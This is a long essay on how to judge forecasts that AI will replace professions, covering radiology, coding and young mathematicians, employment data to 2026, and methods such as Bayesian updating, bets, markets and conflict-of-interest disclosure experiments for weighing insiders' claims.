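Employment of radiologists grew instead. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. An article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress reported that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000 that year.

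Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is partly fair. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% while finding at least as many cancers. But his advice was about how many radiologists to train, and reading images is only part of their job. Researchers who followed radiologists in three Canadian hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors.

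If AI took over all the reading at no cost, each scan would need only 64% as much of a radiologist's time, and hospitals could manage with 36% fewer radiologists. But if quicker, cheaper reading led doctors to order 56% more scans, hospitals would need just as many radiologists as before, because 0.64 × 1.56 is about 1. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but he had no special knowledge of how radiologists spend their day or how many scans doctors would order, and his forecast depended on both. That lack of knowledge explains his error better than his tie to Google does.

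These forecasts can also change the professions they describe. In a survey of British medical students published in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. If enough students act on such forecasts, the profession shrinks regardless of what AI can do, or the remaining radiologists become scarcer and better paid.

### Whose code counts

Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Anthropic had released Claude Code, a tool that writes software, two weeks earlier.

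If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast was about right. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside the company and at some of the companies it worked with. Over the following months, Google said AI wrote about half of its code. The share was lower still for programmers in general. One study estimated that AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at the end of 2024. That share would have had to triple in nine months to match the forecast. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly exercise in scoring AI forecasts, Taylor marks Amodei's as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure.

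The objection to counting lines is sound, because AI's share of the code can rise without programmers losing work. Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week, as she did before AI, and AI adds 9,000 lines of tests and routine code that nobody would have bothered to write. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer has lost no work. Amodei himself said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

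Inside Anthropic, Amodei could measure what he was forecasting and partly control it by encouraging his engineers to use the tool. He didn't have the same view of the code at banks, hospitals or car makers, and the forecast failed there.

### Unemployment and the end of all jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned in an interview with Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The US unemployment rate that month was 4.2%. Since the Second World War it has exceeded 10% only in 1982–83 and in 2020.

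Amodei's "could" is as hard to score as Ken Ono's "might". If unemployment is still 5% in June 2030, Amodei can say he only described a possibility. If it reaches 12% after a banking crisis, many people will credit him anyway, because he set no test for whether AI was the cause. In Taylor's collection, Guive Assadi makes a checkable forecast on almost the same question, giving a less than 30% chance that American unemployment will stay above 10% for any six months within five years.

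In August 2025 a social media user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk replied, "Your estimates are about right." He sells AI through xAI and is developing humanoid robots at Tesla, so the claim favours both businesses. "All jobs" is a clear threshold but an extremely high one, because one person still working would refute the forecast. Even a machine able to do every job would need factories to build it and customers willing to accept it.

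The LEAP panel's forecast was much milder. Its median expert expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. That would mean about 4.5% fewer jobs than the trend (1.02/1.068 = 0.955), which office workers would notice as slower hiring.

Taylor found that most of the collected forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, including one that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor warns of selection bias in the collection, so it is weak evidence of what most informed people thought.

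### What employment data showed by late 2026

The clearest signs of an effect are among young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

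Firms mostly reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing more. Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of job losses across the economy.

They also say they have not shown that AI is the cause. In one version of the analysis, young workers' employment fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees shrinks the difference to 9.1 points, and with further adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. The market for new graduates may have weakened because of AI or for some other reason, and this adjustment can't show which. The gap is also larger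 in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Quoting the study without its date can also mislead. Earlier versions gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation. By the present measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four points since then, rather than the six points found by comparing the first headline figure with the latest.

Researchers on both sides of this dispute have ties to AI companies. OpenAI staff helped create the main ratings of occupations' exposure to AI, and Anthropic supplies the data on whether people use AI to replace a task or to help with it. Erik Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that advises companies on using AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who call the Stanford diagnosis "flawed", are economists at Google. It isn't obvious which way a Google economist would be biased, because an AI company may want investors to believe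 that its product can do any job and voters to believe that it hasn't put anyone out of work. The payroll data give their criticism some support, since exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. But adjusting for rising interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, barely changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, France's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent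 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that use AI intensively and other companies.

The headline of Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes people who work from home as the first to be "replaced" by AI. The figure behind it is a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. People who were never hired have lost an opportunity, but AI has not replaced them in a job they held.

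Canadian evidence gives less support to the idea that AI is reducing hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of a substantial effect. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a generally weak job market. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also reports little evidence of a large effect, though it reports hints that some people in the most exposed occupations have more trouble finding work.

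Call centres are a harder test, because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment had dropped 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The fall started in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who left call centres found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay. In the United States, job losses have again been among the young, while the number of older customer service representatives has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its members, who run contact centres and other outsourced services, had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The association has an interest in reporting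 growth, but calls that leave the United States may well go to workers in the Philippines before they are automated.

So far, the evidence fits the LEAP experts' forecast much better than Amodei's or Musk's. It can't settle whether Amodei or Musk is right, because the American payroll data stop in June 2026 and companies are slow to reorganise. Genre and Parpais, using a survey of about 7,000 firms, found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Those firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

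### From a task to a profession

AI can perform a profession's central task without ending the profession. For the profession to end, AI must do that task reliably enough that people need not redo the work, and at a lower total cost than a person, including the cost of checking. AI must also handle the job's other tasks, or employers must be able to give them to someone else. Demand must not grow enough to keep people busy, and law and custom must permit the change.

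Reliability matters more when failures do more harm. OpenAI's mathematical model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems it tried in October, which was a major success because a failed proof harms nobody. An employer whose payroll system got only 6% of salaries right would soon be sued.

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes how AI may replace workers whose tasks it automates but may also raise demand for workers by making them more productive. It concludes that existing studies cannot yet determine the total effect. Law can also delay the replacement of workers even when the technology works. American rules, for example, require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram.

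A forecaster who is nearly certain about the first step can easily carry that confidence over to the last. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that AI will be able to do a profession's central task by 2035. If she thinks about each of the other five conditions in turn (reliability, cost, other tasks, demand, and law and custom) and gives each a 70% chance once the earlier ones hold, her forecast for the end of the profession should be

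0.95 × 0.7⁵ = 0.16.

The numbers are invented, but an engineer who says 90% on stage must believe that each of those five conditions is about 98% likely. A forecast that the profession will lose only a fifth of its jobs can come true under much weaker conditions.

AI companies have private information about how capable and reliable their models are and how much they cost to run. They can also see what customers ask the models to do, and Anthropic publishes some of this data. They know little about how a hospital divides up its doctors' time, and no more than anyone else about what a legislature will require in 2030. Even for the economy as a whole, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about how fast AI will improve explains almost none of the uncertainty about growth.

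### Why mathematics may fall first

Success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how well AI will do other work. Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued this after the 2025 Olympiad results, in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He thought it plausible that, for several years around 2030, AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse than them at most white-collar jobs.

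Hilton's main reason was that a computer can verify a formal proof, so a company can train a model on enormous numbers of problems without paying anyone to mark the answers. He thought current models were not far from being able to generate the problems and translate informal arguments into formal ones. Nobody can mark the running of a small business that way, because it may take a year to find out whether a decision was good, and collecting such data is slow and expensive. A commenter added that the only consequence of a failed attempt in mathematics is having to try again, which is true of very few jobs.

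Hilton also extrapolated revenue. AI companies were earning about 0.01% of world output, and if that share grew tenfold every four years, it would reach only about 1% by 2033. He called even this a very bullish forecast by ordinary standards. Revenue has since grown faster than he projected. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone earns $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.06% of world output, while Hilton's projection had the whole industry reaching 0.1% only in 2029. This weakens this part of his case, though fast-growing revenue doesn't show that AI is replacing workers.

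The main objection came from a commenter, who raised an effect that Hilton had deliberately left out. The commenter argued that an AI far better than people at everything easy to check would greatly speed up AI research, since much of programming is easy to check. Faster research could then produce models that are also good at work that is harder to check, and the gap between mathematics and other jobs might close quickly. The commenter still agreed that a gap of several years was plausible.

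The first half of Hilton's forecast now looks very good. Employment figures up to mid-2026 match the second half, but they would look much the same in the early months of a faster change.

### Theorems and the people who prove them

Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, thinks AI has overtaken mathematicians at proving theorems, but he is far less certain about their careers. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he does not expect ever again to prove a theorem because somebody needs him to. Yet when his graduate students ask what careers await them, he writes, "I no longer have any clue what to tell them."

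David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning startup, takes from the mathematician Bill Thurston the idea that the real product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis argues that theorems served as a measure of that product. For centuries hardly anybody could settle a big conjecture without inventing new concepts, so a proof was good evidence that the concepts behind it were valuable. AI can break that link by settling a conjecture without leaving behind any idea that people can use.

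Bessis's own career illustrates the difference. He thinks his most original work was a set of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. Other mathematicians later built on them in a 700-page book. But his reputation came from a different paper, in which he used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture.

Bessis admits that mathematicians who start saying this just as machines overtake them will seem to be making a convenient excuse. He is also selling a book that makes a similar case. But he wrote it before the present boom, and Thurston died in 2012, so neither adopted the view in response to the recent results. In spring 2026, Bessis imagined a company producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof came that November and was more than eight times as long.

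Even if Bessis is right about what mathematics is for, young mathematicians still have reason to worry about their jobs. He says himself that only theorems could "put bread on the table". If hiring committees have been judging candidates by their theorems, they may have no idea how to judge directly the thing that theorems were used to measure. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that committees rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and less on papers alone. Ono's warning that the profession might cease to exist will come true only if universities don't make some change of this kind, or if they make it and decide that they need far fewer people.

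| Condition | Mathematics in late 2026 | What AI companies know |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Computers can check formal proofs, and failures do little harm | Success rates, including those of unreleased models |
| Cost | Very roughly $1,100 to $10,800 per result in October, counting failed attempts | What their models cost to run |
| Other tasks | Teaching, supervising, explaining and choosing questions remain | Little beyond what any mathematician could tell them |
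| Demand | Universities and funders pay for posts, not for each theorem | No more than other people |
| Law and custom | Tenure protects most senior professors but not postdocs | No more than other people |

Mathematics is unusually exposed on the first two conditions, and lower prices may not raise demand for it. Cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them, but few people outside universities buy theorems in pure mathematics at any price. Teaching protects academic posts as long as students keep enrolling. Any losses would probably show first in hiring, because American and French firms cut hiring rather than dismissing staff, and tenure makes dismissal much harder for universities than for firms. A mathematics department could shrink for twenty years without dismissing any professors, while hardly any of its doctoral students found jobs.

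### What young mathematicians expect

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed the mathematicians most at risk from AI, those early in their careers, for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). The survey began as a questionnaire for one department, whose students wanted to write to the faculty about the problems AI was causing them, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). It spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions replied anonymously.

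*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely to stay. About 76% thought AI would make a tenured job harder to get, and 7% thought it would make it easier. 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

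Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and all of them answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They may have become more pessimistic since. On the other hand, the sample was not random. The questionnaire grew out of a complaint about AI and people passed it on to their friends, so it probably reached worried people more often than calm ones. Nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't reply.

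The question was also about a change, so the answers don't show how many people will leave. A student who went from 95% to 90% sure of staying gave the same answer as one who went from 90% to 10%. DeepTech nevertheless reported in its headline that 70% of graduate students were thinking of quitting. Romero's subtitle is "This is what a dying field looks like", although he explains in the text that the answers don't necessarily predict what people will do. Many would have left anyway. Across the sciences, 53% of people with a new doctorate leave academia immediately, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

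The answers are better evidence about which jobs young mathematicians would accept. Senior professors often suggest that people could explain and organise the proofs that machines find. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than do only that. Some doubted that anyone would fund such work. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year that a university might pay a postdoc with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. The comparison omits a postdoc's other work, including teaching, but an administrator short of money might also ignore that work.

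The work is already changing for those who stay, in ways that a count of jobs would not show. One research group had agreed to tackle a problem together without AI, and had spent months on it when they described it to a visitor. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete proof written by AI. Some respondents have stopped discussing unfinished work or listing open questions at the end of their papers.

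There has been little new money. In October the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, checks of AI-assisted results and common standards. A commenter on Terence Tao's blog calculated that this would support only a few dozen postdocs for two years. Nearly 70% of the survey's respondents feared that money for pure mathematics would move to private AI laboratories, but this figure does not measure actual budgets.

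Hiring figures will take longer. American universities advertise most of their permanent posts about a year before the job starts, so the mathematicians who took up posts in autumn 2026 mostly answered advertisements from before AI had settled any famous conjecture. The hiring season now under way is the first that could show an effect. If the number of posts falls, worries about federal funding could also be a cause. The Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half for 2026, which gave departments a reason to be cautious regardless of what AI could do.

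## How to weigh a forecast from someone with a stake

A founder's shares are relevant to how far to trust her word, but not to whether her arguments are sound. If critics point to her shares, she can fairly accuse them of the *ad hominem* fallacy, which is attacking the person instead of what the person said, only when they are using the shares to dismiss an argument.

Listeners who can check an argument's premises and reasoning don't need to know who is making it. Jacob Hilton's argument that AI would advance fastest in mathematics, because a computer can mark proofs, is exactly as good from a former OpenAI employee as it would be from a critic of OpenAI. But a claim like "I've used our next model and it's far better" is testimony. Listeners can't check it, so its value depends on how reliable the speaker is, and a financial stake is relevant to that.

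Woods argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that pointing to a motive raises a doubt about an opponent's good faith, and that this is not a logical mistake as long as the doubt stays provisional. But it may not stay provisional, because unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant, as Yap warns in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*. A reader who learns about a founder's shares may therefore discount her arguments as well as her testimony.

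Walton, a philosopher who specialised in fallacies, accepts in *One-Sided Arguments* that bias is normal in everyday argument and is not in itself a reason to criticise someone. It becomes a fault when the discussion is supposed to be balanced. By that standard, a founder may be one-sided when pitching to investors, who expect it, but not when advising students on their careers.

### Splitting a forecast

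Most forecasts mix argument and testimony. Suppose an engineer at an AI company says: "Our model solves three times as many research problems as it did a year ago, and I've seen the next one do much better. A computer can check proofs, so we can train on as many as we like. I'm 90% sure that half of all mathematics jobs will be gone by 2036."

The company may have published the figures behind her first claim. If so, listeners can look them up and see who chose the problems instead of relying on her word. Only she and her colleagues have seen the next model, so her claim about it is pure testimony and her stake counts in full. Her point about checking proofs is an argument, and so is the step from there to jobs, but that step is missing most of its premises, including any about why universities employ mathematicians. It would be more useful to ask her for those than to ask about her shares.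 The 90% is also testimony, because it reports how she weighs everything she knows, and nobody else can inspect that.

Sceptics' forecasts can also be divided into argument and testimony. If a professor says that language models only recombine what they have read, and adds that he has tried them and found them useless, the first claim is an argument and the second is testimony.

An argument helps only listeners who can follow it. Another engineer may be able to assess an argument about training methods that everyone else has to take on trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning that the layperson cannot tell whether it is true. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, how third parties rate their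 competence, what interests and biases they have, and how accurate they have been in the past.

If one of two experts answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if a layperson can't follow the details. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign. Someone who gives the same talk to investors every week will have them.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* disputes this approach and questions whether judging the experts reliably leaves a layperson with a better-justified belief. That is a serious problem when the layperson never learns who was right. Forecasts are easier to judge, because the answer may eventually become public. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only experts can predict it today, but anyone on the street there that day will be able to see whether they were right.

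### How far a "yes" should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone next year, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. She asks an expert with no stake, who says "yes" with probability 0.8 if AI will reach the milestone and 0.2 if it won't. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a "yes" raises her odds to 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a 50% chance.

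An expert with a stake says "yes" more readily, with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. A "yes" is then only 1.36 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.95/0.7), so it raises the listener's odds from 0.25 to 0.34, or from a belief of 20% to about 25%. A "no" is one-sixth as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.05/0.3), so it lowers the listener's belief to 4%.

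| | Belief after a "yes" | Belief after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert without a stake | 50% | 6% |
| Expert with a stake | 25% | 4% |

The interested expert will say "yes" three times out of four (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.75), which raises the probability only from 20% to about 25%. When she says "no", the probability falls to 4%.

No one can look up how often a particular insider says "yes" to false claims. Medical research suggests how rare a "no" from someone with a stake can be. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding, though the companies may also have picked better drugs to study. But a rough guess at the insider's rate is often good enough. If she says "yes" to false claims half the time instead of 70% of the time, her "yes" raises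 the belief to 32%. If she does so 90% of the time, it raises it to 21%. Both are well below the 50% that a disinterested expert would have justified.

### Why a discount is not a reversal

Even in the worst of these cases, the listener's belief does not fall below 20%. The insider's "yes" could lower it only if she were more likely to say "yes" when the claim was false than when it was true, and owning shares gives no reason to expect that. If a founder praises her product whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20%. Dropping to 5% would treat her praise as evidence against the claim.

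Walton (2007) notes that critical questions can either rebut an argument from expert opinion or undercut it. A rebuttal gives a reason to think the expert's conclusion is false, while undercutting only takes away a reason to think it is true. A financial stake undercuts a forecast, just as Thomas Bloom's correction undercut OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems.

Leaving out evidence can make a claim less credible. If a company says its model has proved a theorem but doesn't publish a computer-checked proof when it easily could, listeners have reason to believe the claim less. They would have the same reason if the speaker had no financial stake.

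### When ten colleagues agree

Suppose nine of the insider's colleagues also say "yes". Multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.7 ten times, once for each person, raises them from 0.25 to 5.3, which is a probability of 84%. Ten answers that are each weak evidence would together make the claim very likely.

Multiplying like this is correct only if the answers are independent given whether the claim is true. People at one company see the same test results, sit in the same meetings and own the same shares, so when one of them is wrong the others probably are too.

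Goldman works out what a second expert adds. Write X for the first expert's "yes" and Y for the second's. The likelihood ratio for both together is

P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false).

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he follows the first expert 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, because the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. His agreement counts only if he is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when she is wrong, for example, because he ran his own tests or went through her reasons and was ready to object.

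Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. If experienced researchers who could defer to anyone all defer to the same engineer, their choice is evidence that she is good.

Colleagues' answers probably fall between full independence and pure repetition. If each "yes" after the first has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, all ten raise the belief to 34%, well short of 84%.

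Dissent is much more informative than assent. Even if every answer were independent, it would take about six "yes" answers to cancel one "no". An agreement that keeps one dissenter quiet can therefore deprive the public of more information than several enthusiastic colleagues provide.

### Exact terms, bets and markets

An insider's forecast is more informative if she loses something by being wrong, or if other people can check it. The easiest way to start is to specify exactly what she is predicting and by when.

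In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website thirty precise questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of them, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) could tell that the readers were overconfident before anyone knew the answers, because their ranges conflicted. On how AI would rank in a programming contest, no possible result fell inside more than half of the ranges. At least half of the readers had to be wrong, when only about a tenth should be, though any of them could have been certain of being right by answering 0 to 100%. He found the same overconfidence throughout, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

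Exact terms are still hard to choose well. Carlini capped the answers to one question at $3 trillion, then found that many readers expected the figure to reach or pass the cap by 2030. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code also had an exact threshold, but it was measured in lines, and he didn't say whose code he meant.

A public bet makes a wrong forecast cost money. Daniel Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu showed a limit on the probability each man assigned to the claim, and it ended in a public concession. But a bet between a mathematician and a founder may not restrain both equally. Suppose a founder privately thinks a claim is 60% likely, says 90%, and offers to risk $900 to win $100. On average the bluff costs her 0.4 × $900 − 0.6 × $100 = $300. If she owns $10 million in shares and the bet raises their price by a hundredth of 1%, she gains $1,000. The same offer from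 a graduate student with no shares is better evidence of what he believes.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. An insider who knows the price is wrong can profit by trading, and nobody has to decide whether to trust her. The best-known evidence that this can work comes from elections. Berg, Nelson and Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums, with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time. Erikson and Wlezien objected that a poll is not a forecast, and that polls do better than the market when adjusted for how early leads usually shrink.

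Questions about AI seldom have a fixed date or as many traders as elections do. The Manifold traders who doubted that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 were betting play money. Even with real money, long deadlines can distort prices. To someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today, even if the event is certain, so they wouldn't buy it at 70 cents to correct the price. Markets are therefore least useful for the forecasts about professions that people most want to check. A company could also push up the price of contracts on its own success by buying them, then quote that price, which would cost little in a market with few traders.

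### Records and admissions

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. He adds that some successes, such as first landing a spacecraft on the moon, are hard to explain by luck because the experts had to find one answer among countless possible ones. Most AI forecasts are closer to yes-or-no questions, which people often get right by luck, so it takes many forecasts to show skill.

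A forecaster's track record also depends on who scores it. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that scores AI forecasts, tracks 56 predictions by three people, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm. The site marks as confirmed a prediction that big technology companies would earn at least $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Its evidence is more than $270 billion in revenue from three cloud computing businesses, with the caveat that companies don't report AI revenue separately. Those businesses also sell a lot of ordinary computing. The site also scores as a prediction the claim that no major AI company has promised a fixed amount of resources for making advanced AI safe, which describes the present.

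According to the site, its assessments are AI-assisted and readers should check the sources. Its hit rate counts only predictions specific enough to resolve, which is reasonable but can favor vague forecasters. A forecaster who gets six of ten specific predictions right scores 60%, while one who makes a single specific but safe prediction and nine vague ones can score 100%.

Admissions against interest are valuable for the same reason as the interested "no" in the example, but they can mislead in two ways. The speaker may be honest but mistaken, as Anthropic was when it played down the prospects of its August 2026 work on the Riemann hypothesis. Or the speaker may be trying to gain credibility, as when a founder admits a small weakness so that people will believe her next large claim. Research cited in Daylian Cain's work on conflicts of interest found that managers who gave bad news about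 future earnings seemed more credible afterwards, at least for a while.

### Independent tests and checked proofs

Eleven mathematicians, not the AI companies, chose the problems for First Proof, the February 2026 challenge. They picked ten lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a theorem, from papers they had written but not released. Anyone could try to prove them with AI within a week. Since the papers were unreleased, a model could not succeed by finding the answer in an old paper, as GPT-5 had with the Erdős problems. Everyone also knew there were ten problems, so a company could not hide its number of failures by reporting only its successes.

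Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, may have done better than OpenAI's, which produced five correct proofs. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that Aletheia seemed to get six, though experts disagreed about one. Each system solved several problems that the other did not, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight. Public models solved only three, even when outside groups linked several together. "The performance was higher than I expected," said Litt, who was not involved. The test was much better evidence for the companies' claims about their models than another announcement would have been.

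With only ten problems, however, a model that solves five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). Many companies also declined to enter, so the results are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Google's team said that its method involved "absolutely no human intervention", but the organisers could not confirm this. Judging the answers was also hard. According to Litt, the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with mistakes where a reader could easily miss them.

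For the second round, the organisers decided to run the models themselves and hire anonymous reviewers. Part of the money was to come from AI companies' donations, which gives the test a small conflict of interest.

A computer-checked proof removes the need to trust the speaker, whatever their motives. Suppose a company that badly needs good news says its model has proved a theorem, and a listener thinks the claim is 20% likely to be true. The company then publishes a proof that passes the checker. If the chance of this is 90% when the claim is true and 1 in 10,000 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 9,000 and the listener's belief rises to 99.96%.

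A specialist can usually confirm that the file states the right theorem by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the proof. But a checked proof is evidence only for the theorem it proves. If a company's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed every check, that would not be evidence for the company's claims about employment.

### What happens when speakers disclose a stake

Employers, journals and regulators often rely on disclosure, which takes less effort than any of these remedies. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure helps the people it is meant to protect.

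In their experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators of the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. A note under the advice told some estimators about this conflict. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages.

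| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect a discount, like the speaker in the cheap talk model who adds back whatever the listener subtracts. They also suggest that advisers may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

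The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. This was luck, because students tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice happened to offset that. Individual guesses were still less accurate because they varied more.

Cain and his co-authors avoided this problem in a second experiment, with 261 people and four real houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained when estimators guessed high suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. After disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, which was less than the extra $19,000 of exaggeration, and they earned over a third less. In a later replication, advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure, but with little or no sign that estimators' guesses became less accurate.

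Warnings can fail even when no adviser reacts to them. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the figure, and telling them that it came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. A reader who sees "90%" in a headline may likewise shift her estimate towards 90%, even if she knows about the speaker's shares. Writing down her own probability first gives her a starting point that the headline cannot have influenced.

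Other experiments found that disclosure helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe cases where it reduced bias because listeners got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, because listeners could punish bad advice, or because advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. They doubt that these results carry over to medicine. In several of the experiments, advisers knew a narrow range for the true value, so any estimate outside it was plainly a lie, whereas real advisers are often sincerely biased and nobody can prove it. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the distinction is useful for judging AI insiders, who are easier to catch misstating what a model did last week than misjudging the job market of 2036.

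*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common whether or not advisors disclosed their interests.

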